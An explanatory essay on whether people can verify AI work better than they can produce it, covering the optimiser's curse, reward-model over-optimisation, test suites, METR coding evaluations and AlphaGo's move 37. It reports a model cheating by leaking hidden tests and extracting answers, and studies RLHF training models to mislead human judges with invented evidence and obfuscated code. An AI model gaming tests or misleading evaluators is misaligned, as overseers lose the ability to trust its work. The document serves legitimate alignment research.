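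When commenters objected that anyone can tell whether a chair is comfortable, Wentworth replied that his neck had often become sore at a desk. The chair and screen put his neck at an awkward angle, which he corrected for without noticing, and the pain came much later. People can easily buy a chair with the properties they know how to check, but those aren't all the properties that matter to them. He expects that people who delegate difficult work to AI will likewise get work that is good in the ways they can check but bad in other ways.

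He also rejects the argument from NP. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so P ≠ NP shows at most that checking is easier than finding where checking is easy already. He thinks most real problems lie outside it, and gives several examples:

- A shopper wants the fridge that best serves their long-term values. They can't write a test for this, because they don't fully know their values.
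- A hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that can't be tested in advance. It fails at launch, and the worker who built one connector can't tell whether that part was to blame.
- A contractor delivers a large piece of code. Stating exactly what it should do, in a form that a verification program can use, may take as much work as writing the code.

A commenter objected that NP is a class of formal mathematical problems and that choosing a fridge isn't a formal problem. The commenter is right, and Wentworth uses the term loosely, but choosing a fridge is still just as hard. In the notation above, the shopper has no checking program V and doesn't know how to write one.

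His most vivid example is from an earlier post, *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. A person asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that they can build in a garage. The design works, and the person publishes the plans, which also make it possible for anyone to build a thermonuclear weapon at home. The model would have told them this if they had asked whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, but they never asked.

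The user in this story can check the generator as thoroughly as they like, and every test they think of will succeed because it does supply power safely. The model doesn't lie, and the user could probably understand the answer to the missing question, but they don't think to ask it. More time or expertise in building generators wouldn't necessarily help them think of it. Publishing the plans also removes the usual remedy of waiting for a fault to appear and then correcting it.

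One sceptical reader commented that any tool can do harm and that a useful argument must show the risk to be reasonably large. Wentworth answered with a story about an aeroplane that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots kept pulling the wrong one until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. He wanted AI systems to have safety built in too, because otherwise every user has to avoid every mistake. The sceptic replied that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and that we could keep relying partly on human care while AI helps to improve safety. Another reader thought the story was about misuse, since even a perfectly obedient system could spread a dangerous technology, and suggested restricting access to such models.

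A company could partly fix this problem by having a model list the dangers of every design, whether or not the user asks. As with the rubber wheel, the company would only need to do this once. It would help with dangers that the model recognises and reports honestly, but people who don't trust the model can't assume that it will do both.

### Easier than producing, or easy enough?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied under Wentworth's 2024 post that Wentworth had attacked the claim that verification is easy, when the actual claim is that verification is easier than generation. Shah said he didn't much care whether his fridge had unnoticed faults, unless building a better fridge would have been easier than noticing them. Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, also said that the post misrepresented Christiano. He accused Wentworth of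 defending the modest claim that some properties are hard to verify while suggesting that most important ones are.

Wentworth answered that his argument needed only one property that nobody can verify. If a system must have that property for people to survive it, then people can't safely outsource the work of making the system safe. The properties he suggested included whether a system is strategically deceptive and whether it builds another AI. Xu responded that deception takes many forms, some of which people can detect, and that detecting those gives evidence about the system as a whole.

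Shah's distinction settles the argument about household goods but not the one about dangerous systems. People gain a great deal from products they couldn't make themselves, even imperfect ones, so for household goods it is enough that choosing is easier than building. With dangerous systems, people need to know that a judgement is reliable in absolute terms, because someone who is better at spotting a backdoor than at building the software that contains it can still miss the backdoor.

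Christiano himself replied to an earlier, more formal example of Wentworth's. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Christiano answered that a person who asks for such a program and gets one they can't follow can ask for a clearer one. Wentworth objected that an adversary would look for a program that only seems clear. They then argued about software security, with Wentworth maintaining that it is easier to write secure code than to verify that someone else's code is secure. Christiano agreed about arbitrary code, but pointed out that a security hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it. The defender has to search all the code for a hole that the attacker can hide in one place, so Christiano proposed having AI systems do the searching. Researchers have developed this idea into methods such as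 debate.

Having someone point out flaws replaces the hard claim "there is no flaw" with a series of easier ones of the form "here is a flaw". Christiano asked for examples of a vulnerability that people struggle to recognise even when someone points it out. He had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that non-experts could understand the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. Wentworth replied that if a flaw were too subtle to recognise, nobody could show it to Christiano. Christiano suggested testing this in cases where the truth can be checked, since anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking into the system.

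That is a good test of whether people recognise real flaws, but much weaker evidence that the search has found them all. When the helper stops reporting problems, either none are left or it has missed or concealed the rest, and people cannot tell which from the lack of reports alone.

Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, objected instead that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. When Christiano answered that recognising a good encryption system is clearly easier than inventing one, Dai asked how much work it had taken to learn to recognise one. Before anyone could judge AES, a standard method for encrypting data, researchers had to discover the kinds of attack it needed to resist. Dai guessed that designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps a tenth as much effort as acquiring it, and nobody has yet proved AES secure. His estimate includes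 the years researchers spend learning what to look for, whereas the usual comparison counts only the hours a reviewer spends on a paper.

Christiano thinks judging a result is much easier than producing it in some fields but not in others. He wrote that the gap is massive in mathematics, and that there are similar gaps in physics and computer science. In subjects that depend on complicated judgements, searching for clever arguments achieves little, and evaluation isn't much easier than production. Alignment research seemed to him to be somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its branches. Wentworth agreed that fields differ, and thought the reason was that mathematics and physics have precise definitions of the things they study, while alignment research doesn't yet. Christiano replied that good definitions are also easier to recognise than to invent.

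### From machine checks to no reliable check

The disagreement is easier to follow if tasks are sorted by how people can find out whether a result is good.

| How people can check the result | Examples | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A program marks it | Prime factors, the length of a tour, a Lean proof, the speed of code | Whether the program measures what they want |
| Later events reveal it | A weather forecast, a new product, a chair that someone uses for months | Harm that happens before the answer arrives |
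| Experts judge it with effort | A research paper, a proof written in ordinary language, a security review | Flaws that nobody thought to look for |
| Nobody can judge it reliably | The best fridge for someone's long-term values, the absence of a backdoor planted by a more capable adversary | Large errors, even when everyone agrees |

Even when a machine has checked a formal statement, the statement may not match the world. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes a system's specification, which describes what the system does, from its implementation and from the reality that people care about. A proof about the specification may not hold for the implementation or for reality. The speaker adds that even a small AI model has a few billion parameters, far more than formal verification tools can usefully handle. A program can therefore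 check a proof that an AI model writes long before it can check the model itself.

Judging something by its outcome can be very reliable, but the outcome may come too late. One commenter on Wentworth's post listed technologies that looked good until people had built and sold them, including zeppelins, supersonic passenger aircraft and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Some of their problems took decades to appear. Outcomes are also of little use when nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, as with an economic policy that a whole country adopts at once.

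Results that need expert judgement vary especially widely in how hard they are to judge. Cunningham counts both the soundness of a human-written proof and the quality of an academic paper as taking a lot of effort to verify. But experts can usually follow a proof step by step until they agree, while the NeurIPS committees often disagreed about papers.

A single piece of work can fall into several of these categories. A program can check whether a new app feature passes its tests, which is usually all people mean when they call software "verifiable". Sales figures can later show whether customers want the feature, and an experienced engineer can judge whether the code will be easy to maintain. If a capable adversary wrote the code, there may be no reliable way to rule out a backdoor.

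Tasks can also move between categories. Translating a written proof into Lean, for instance, lets a program do checking that previously required an expert. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei expects AI to become much better at verifiable tasks than at others because verifiable tasks are so much easier to solve, and is excited by the idea of a world where "anything we can measure will be solved". How much that covers depends on how many tasks people can move into the first category without losing what they cared about.

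## What happens when a system is optimised against a judge that makes mistakes?

When a judge picks the best of many candidates, its mistakes affect which one wins. A candidate can come first because it is good or because the judge overrated it, and the winner of a large field usually benefits from both.

### The winner is worse than it looks

The earlier bell-curve example assumed a judge that measures quality perfectly. Suppose instead that each candidate's score S is the sum of its true quality Q and the judge's error E, and that Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected score is 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

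Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they also contribute equally to any particular score:

E[Q | S = s] = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)) = s / 2

The winner's expected true quality is therefore about 2.3. A perfect judge would have found a candidate at 3.2. A developer using the imperfect judge would need about 250,000 candidates to reach 3.2.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment is smaller when the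 options differ in value. Smith and Winkler corrected their simulated figures in 2007, and this pattern still held.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian adjustments, which pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the adjustment halves every score. The forecast becomes accurate, but the candidates stay in the same order, so the same one wins. To pick a better winner, the developer needs a better judge. Averaging the scores of four judges with independent errors would raise the winner's expected quality from 2.3 to 2.9, but it would not correct mistakes that all four judges make.

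### Rare but very large errors

With normally distributed errors, more candidates always lead to a better winner, though it is never as good as its score suggests. This changes if the judge occasionally makes an enormous mistake. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that gives it the highest possible score, whatever its quality, and the judge otherwise works as before.

| Candidates | Quality of winner, perfect judge | Score of winner, normal errors | Quality of winner, normal errors | Quality of winner, normal errors and the bug |
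|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 100 candidates, the chance that any of them triggers the bug is only 10%, so selection still helps. With 10,000, some almost certainly do. One of those wins, and on average it is no better than a candidate picked at random. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's expected score keeps rising, while its true quality rises and then falls. This is *over-optimisation*, an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

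The same thing can happen without a bug if errors have heavier tails than quality. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so extreme values are not very rare. For example, if a score is quality plus error, and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, the error will exceed 10 once in 1,000 candidates. Quality, if normally distributed, will exceed 5 only once in 3.5 million. A candidate with a score of 10 is then almost certainly an ordinary one that the judge greatly overrated. If the errors were also normal, an error of 10 would occur only once in about 10²³ candidates, and a score of 10 would usually be half quality and half error.

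*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. Suppose we accept only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, and keep raising the threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of the accepted candidates approaches the average of all candidates. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper bound, the expected quality grows without limit, despite the judge's errors.

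So it matters a great deal which kind of error real judges make. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On text written by a chatbot, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores did too, while the larger model's were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the researchers also used an algorithm to search for text that the larger model would score very highly, but it found only modest scores. This suggests that the two models' errors are light-tailed, though it isn't proof, because the researchers could see only the scores, not the errors themselves. They also expected that future sources of reward might behave differently. Some of their theorems require errors to be independent of quality, which they thought was probably not true in practice.

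### When the judge only accepts or rejects

Many judges, such as test suites for code, accept or reject each candidate instead of scoring it. Suppose 1% of a model's candidates are right, and the judge accepts all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it accepts all 100 right ones and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted candidates are right.

If p is the share of candidates that are right and f is the share of wrong ones that the checker accepts, then

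P(right | accepted) = p / (p + f(1 − p))

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula, so a developer who keeps sampling until something passes will eventually get an answer, but drawing more samples doesn't make that answer more likely to be right. On a harder problem, where only 0.1% of candidates are right, an accepted answer is right about 9% of the time. To bring this back to half, the checker would have to accept only 0.1% of wrong answers. Harder problems therefore need a stricter checker to maintain the same reliability. Astra could usefully make repeated attempts at Erdős's problems because a Lean checker accepts practically no wrong proofs.

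Wrongly rejecting good answers does less damage, since the developer can usually sample until another good one comes along.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much is lost when nobody can reliably pick out the right answer. They had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attempt 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times each. With 100 attempts, at least one answer was right on 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 this rose to 98.4%. To pick a single answer without an answer key, they tried choosing the most common one, choosing the one a reward model scored highest, and combining the two methods. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts barely improved the results of any of these methods, with the largest gain being from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

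A better judge might have recognised more of the right answers from the reasoning behind them. On an easier set of problems, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers and judged 96 of them valid. The reward model dates from 2024, and newer ones may well pick correct answers more often. The experiment shows how far a judge can lag behind the model it selects from, but it doesn't show that such a lag is inevitable.

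The paper reported more promising results for repeated sampling on software tasks. A cheap model fixed 15.9% of the real bugs in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%. A fix counted as correct if it passed the project's tests. Brown and colleagues warned that those tests gave inconsistent results on 11.3% of the problems, although leaving those problems out made little difference.

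Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked how many programs that pass the usual tests are really correct. They used two sets of simple programming tasks, each available with its original tests or with many more. They had models sample programs until one passed the original tests, then ran that program on the larger set. In one failure, a program meant to return the positive numbers from a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It had passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

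Weaker models produced more of these false passes, as the formula predicts if they produce fewer right answers. A weak model can't catch up with a strong one by sampling, even with unlimited compute, if its programs that pass the tests are right less often than the strong model's first attempts. Several models Stroebl and colleagues tested could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model of the time.

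Making more attempts even made the accepted programs less reliable. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so programs that passed after many attempts were mostly for hard tasks, where right answers are rare. This matters most when a hidden bug does serious harm. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, a program is worth accepting only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. At this ratio, none of the four models with reported results should have made more than five attempts per task, even if the attempts were free. At lower ratios, some models could make many more, and the researchers could not explain why model families differed so much. People had written the tests, and the researchers left open how tests written by a model would compare.

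### Code that passes but is not good enough

Code that passes even a very thorough test suite may still be unwelcome in a real project. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, with a margin of 19 points either way. METR then examined 15 of the agent's contributions by hand, and none was good enough to add to the project without changes. The code often did its main job, but had problems with its own tests, formatting or general quality. The study covered only 18 tasks, so the exact figures are not very informative.

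METR published a larger study in March 2026. Four developers who maintain three well-known projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions to tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, according to the news site The Decoder. METR (2026) concluded that the maintainers would not merge about half of the contributions that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the proportion may be different for current ones. METR also noted that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to feedback, and it did not claim to have found a fundamental limit.

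These agents' scores could be misleading even if the agents didn't exploit the tests. A test measures whether code does a particular thing, but maintainers also care whether they can read the code and build on it. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI noted in 2026 that developers write such tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a good solution that works differently. The first problem can make a benchmark score too high and the second can make it too low, so someone has to look at the code to tell the net effect.

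Sometimes, though, a model does exploit the tests. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task the OpenAI model can complete with 50% success. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, Sol concealed code in its early submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

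The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts, according to METR (2026):

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR considered none of these three figures a robust estimate of what Sol can do. Counting cheating as failure may be too strict, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other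 leading models.

Even the lowest figure depends on METR having caught most of the cheating, because an undetected exploit would count as a success. METR said it might become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. It also thought the wording of the instructions could affect how often a model cheats, so the detected rate doesn't depend only on the model.

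### The curves of over-optimisation

The maintainers' verdicts show that code can pass tests without being good. Tracking how true quality changes as optimisation gets stronger would take an enormous number of careful human ratings, because quality has to be measured at every stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing the human raters with a model.

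Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had earlier trained on human ratings, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this *gold* model to pick the better answer in pairs of answers, and trained *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

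They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the chatbot had moved from where it started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(x) is the probability that the optimised chatbot gives answer x, and π₀(x) is the probability that the original would have given it, then

KL = Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x))

with the sum taken over all possible answers. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it becomes large if the chatbot often gives answers that were once very unlikely. For best-of-n sampling it is simply log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues used its square root, d. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives d = 2.4, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives only d = 3.2.

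The gold score, measured from the starting point, followed a different curve for each method:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit erodes. Setting the slope to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), halfway to the point where its gain has disappeared. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), a little over a third of the way to the point where its own gain has disappeared. The two distances are not directly comparable, because reinforcement learning moves the chatbot much further for the same improvement. When compared by proxy score instead of distance, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

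Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data for up to 1,000 candidates. They then tested it on up to 60,000, and it predicted the results well.

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while β fell steadily as it grew, so the peak came later and was higher. For best-of-n, changing β greatly changes the number of candidates needed to reach the peak. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. If β is half as large, the peak moves to d = 5, or about 200 billion candidates, far more than anyone would sample. A modest improvement in the judge can therefore prevent over-optimisation in practice for best-of-n, but not for reinforcement learning, which can move the model much further from its starting point.

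More training data also improved the proxies, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Surprisingly, it did not exploit the proxy any more than the smaller one did, but the researchers tried only these two sizes.

Normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, since with those errors a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher, and the chatbot will then keep adding words long after they have stopped helping.

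The experiment leaves out the mistakes that human raters make. The gold model stands in for the raters and its ratings count as correct by definition, so a proxy can go wrong only by mispredicting them. When people are the judges, both kinds of error can occur, and researchers have separate evidence that training on ratings can teach models to mislead the raters. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this omission as their main limitation. They also thought that the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

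### How much do more ratings buy?

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for best-of-n sampling on reasoning tasks, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which stronger selection against an imperfect proxy must eventually make the results worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), judges that reason more are not necessarily more robust when a system optimises against them.

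The most useful revision concerns human ratings. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of rating data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation σ, and the judge knows only the results of M comparisons between pairs of answers. If K is the limit on the KL divergence, the largest possible gain in true quality obeys

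gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The second limit follows from a simple argument. M comparisons can mention at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others. At best, then, the system can choose the best of the relevant answers among those 2M, and the best of m draws from a bell curve grows only as √(2 log m).

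Compute can raise K, but beyond a certain point the gain depends only on the number of comparisons, and very weakly. Going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 38%. The formula also implies that developers should let a system drift further only as the logarithm of the amount of data grows. If the ratings come from people, human evaluation is the bottleneck, because more compute can't make up for missing ratings and even a large increase in ratings brings only a small improvement.

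Aouad and colleagues tested the rule in an updated version of the earlier experiment. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of candidates, up to 8,192, at which the gold score peaked. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while M itself explained only 57.1%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell the two apart, but the results with the larger proxies favoured the square root. The pattern held, with a slightly worse fit, when they added noise that changed about a third of the comparison labels.

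A real reward model can improve on the simplified one in an important way by learning about an answer from ratings of similar answers. The good fit suggests that this doesn't change the overall shape, at least in one experiment that used a model as the source of truth. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human ratings as future work.

### Stopping in time

If quality rises before it falls, a developer can try to stop near the peak. A common way to do this in reinforcement learning is to penalise drift, so that training maximises

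expected score − λ × KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system then moves away from its starting point only if the score rises enough to pay for it. Gao and colleagues found that this had much the same effect as stopping early. For a given amount of drift, the penalty did not improve the gold score, although they cautioned that the result might depend on the settings they used.

A system can also raise its average score without improving, while incurring very little penalty. Suppose again that the judge's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, and that training makes one output in 1,000 receive a score of 10,000. The average score rises by about 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.02, roughly a tenth of the 0.19 produced by choosing the better of two candidates. The other 999 outputs are unchanged, and the high-scoring one is not necessarily any good. Kwa and colleagues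 proved that with heavy-tailed errors a system can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence and no improvement in quality.

Their experiments suggest that this loophole did not exist in the reward model they searched. Making 1% of outputs the highest-scoring text they found would have required a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They also note that capping the score prevents unlimited reward. But a cap doesn't fix a judge like the one in the table above, whose bug gives the maximum score.

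Limiting drift protects quality partly by keeping a system close to what it could already do, so a strict limit restricts improvement even when the judge is perfect. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, a divergence of K allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations. Matching a human result five standard deviations above the system's average therefore requires a K of at least 12.5. A developer who caps K at 2 can gain at most two standard deviations.

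Other methods try to improve the judge or make it more cautious. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes training several reward models and treating their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of outputs that look unfamiliar to the reward model. These methods address errors that show up as disagreement or unfamiliarity, but if all the models learned the same mistake from the same ratings, they will all give a high score to a bad answer that looks familiar.

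Developers can also collect new ratings as the system changes and retrain the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Moving from one round to two therefore adds as much as moving from eight to sixteen, and every added round requires new ratings. The researchers expected the formula to break down when the rounds become very short.

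All of this makes over-optimisation more manageable, but a developer still has to decide where to stop. Gao and colleagues could find where the gold score peaked because they had the gold scores, which they also used to calculate α and β. A developer who has only the proxy score sees it keep rising as the system passes that peak.

Finding the peak takes much less human work than rating everything. The developer can save versions of the system at several points and have people carefully rate a sample from each. Suppose quality and rating error both have a standard deviation of 1, and the developer wants to detect a difference of 0.2 between two versions. With m ratings of each version, the standard error of the difference is 2/√m, so about 400 ratings per version make the difference twice its standard error. This method is practical when people can judge the work but lack the time to rate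 all of it.

The calculation assumes that the raters' errors cancel out. If people overrate confident, well-written answers in the same way as the reward model that learned from them, their average rating will keep rising while quality falls. Collecting 40,000 ratings instead of 400 will make the estimate of that average more precise, but it won't correct the shared bias.

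## How well do people judge work that is better than their own?

To find a bias that all raters share, researchers need to learn the right answer from a source other than the raters. The rules of Go decide who has won, so a match in March 2016 showed unusually clearly how experts judge a player stronger than themselves.

### Move 37

DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to one of Lee's. The shape is common, but players normally use it closer to the edge of the board.

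Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently because he thought someone had entered the move wrongly. A Go player who watched the broadcast recalls in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37* that commentators first suspected a slip, then said they didn't understand the move, then said such moves were known to be bad, and only later changed their minds. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

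AlphaGo won the second game, and later the match by four games to one. In Google's log of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Redmond called the game beautiful and innovative.

Later assessments of move 37 are more modest. The main developer of the Go program KataGo wrote that modern programs rate the position about the same before and after the move, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options about as good. KataGo's network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. In 2019 the analysis site AI Sensei reported that KataGo would have played the same move after one other exchange. Move 37 was therefore a good move that the experts at first took for a mistake, but it probably didn't decide the game.

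The result could show who was the stronger player because people can see who won without understanding the moves. But AlphaGo might have won in spite of move 37, so the result could not establish whether that move was good. Judging the move took stronger programs, which had learned from enormous numbers of finished games, each scored by the rules.

People also could not judge a move's quality by how surprising it was. Lee's brilliant move 78 in the fourth game was just as improbable by Google's figures. AlphaGo answered it with a real mistake and lost. In the fifth game, Redmond thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a similar mistake, while Google said it might have been a creative new idea. AlphaGo won that game, but the win again did not show whether the move was good.

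KataGo's developer doubts that anyone could usefully explain move 37 in words, because judging it depends on a feeling for which positions will turn out better over the next 50 to 100 moves. He thinks that professionals who now have a better feeling for such moves developed it mainly by practising with the programs and from the way people have played since. They could trust this feedback because the programs had shown their strength by winning. People who want to learn to judge economic policies better than today's experts have no program with a comparable record to learn from.

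But people can see some errors that a stronger player misses. In one game against a program trained to beat it, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% by move 9, then later fell into a trap that, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a human would easily have seen. KataGo's developer says that professionals can still occasionally out-calculate the best programs in sharp tactical fights, but that nobody outplays them in long-term judgement. How well someone can judge stronger play therefore depends on the kind of question as well as on the player's strength.

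### Three kinds of error

Redmond at first made a *false rejection*, mistaking good work for bad because he didn't understand it. The opposite error is a *false acceptance*, in which a judge approves bad work because it looks good. A third error is a *missing question*, in which a judge correctly answers every question asked but never asks the one that matters. The user in Wentworth's story made this error by not asking whether the garage fusion generator could become a bomb.

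These errors have different effects when a system trains on the judgements. If AlphaGo had learned from Redmond's ratings instead of from wins, it would have learned from a false rejection not to play move 37, and would have stayed closer to human play. A false acceptance rewards bad work, so training produces more of it, which is how over-optimisation begins. When the judge misses a question, whatever they overlooked doesn't affect the score, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

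Researchers can count false rejections and false acceptances if they know the right answers. Questions that judges fail to ask are much harder to count, because an experiment usually tells the judges what to look for.

### More approval, but no more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after it is trained on human approval. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. A person with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem. A person who could run the program and write tests for it had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

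The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language well, and they earned more for correct decisions. For the reading task, the researchers trained a model against two reward models. The specialised one was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the general one on users' votes on which of two chatbot answers was better. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the judges, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

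| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. With the specialised reward model, the judges ended up less accurate than chance.

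The table also allows an estimate of how much each error grew. Let A be the share of all answers that judges wrongly accept, and R the share that they wrongly reject. The error rate is A + R. The approval rate is A plus the correct answers that judges don't reject, so if accuracy stays constant,

change in A = (change in error rate + change in approval) / 2

For programming, this gives a rise of about 14 points in false acceptances and almost no change in false rejections. With the specialised reward model, training raised false acceptances by about 11 points and false rejections by about 5.

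Wen and colleagues looked at how the judges went wrong. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Wrong programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts. Some passed every test a judge wrote, whereas wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first one. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

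The experiment is only indirect evidence of how a lack of skill limits judges. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and their work was no better than the judges' own. The judges mainly lacked time, since people reading without a time limit had established the correct answers.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the reading experiment. They had wanted to build on the experiment, but noticed that their trained models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

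The code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the model being trained. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classed 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The model being trained therefore usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model lacked the information to identify it, so training could mainly make the writing more persuasive.

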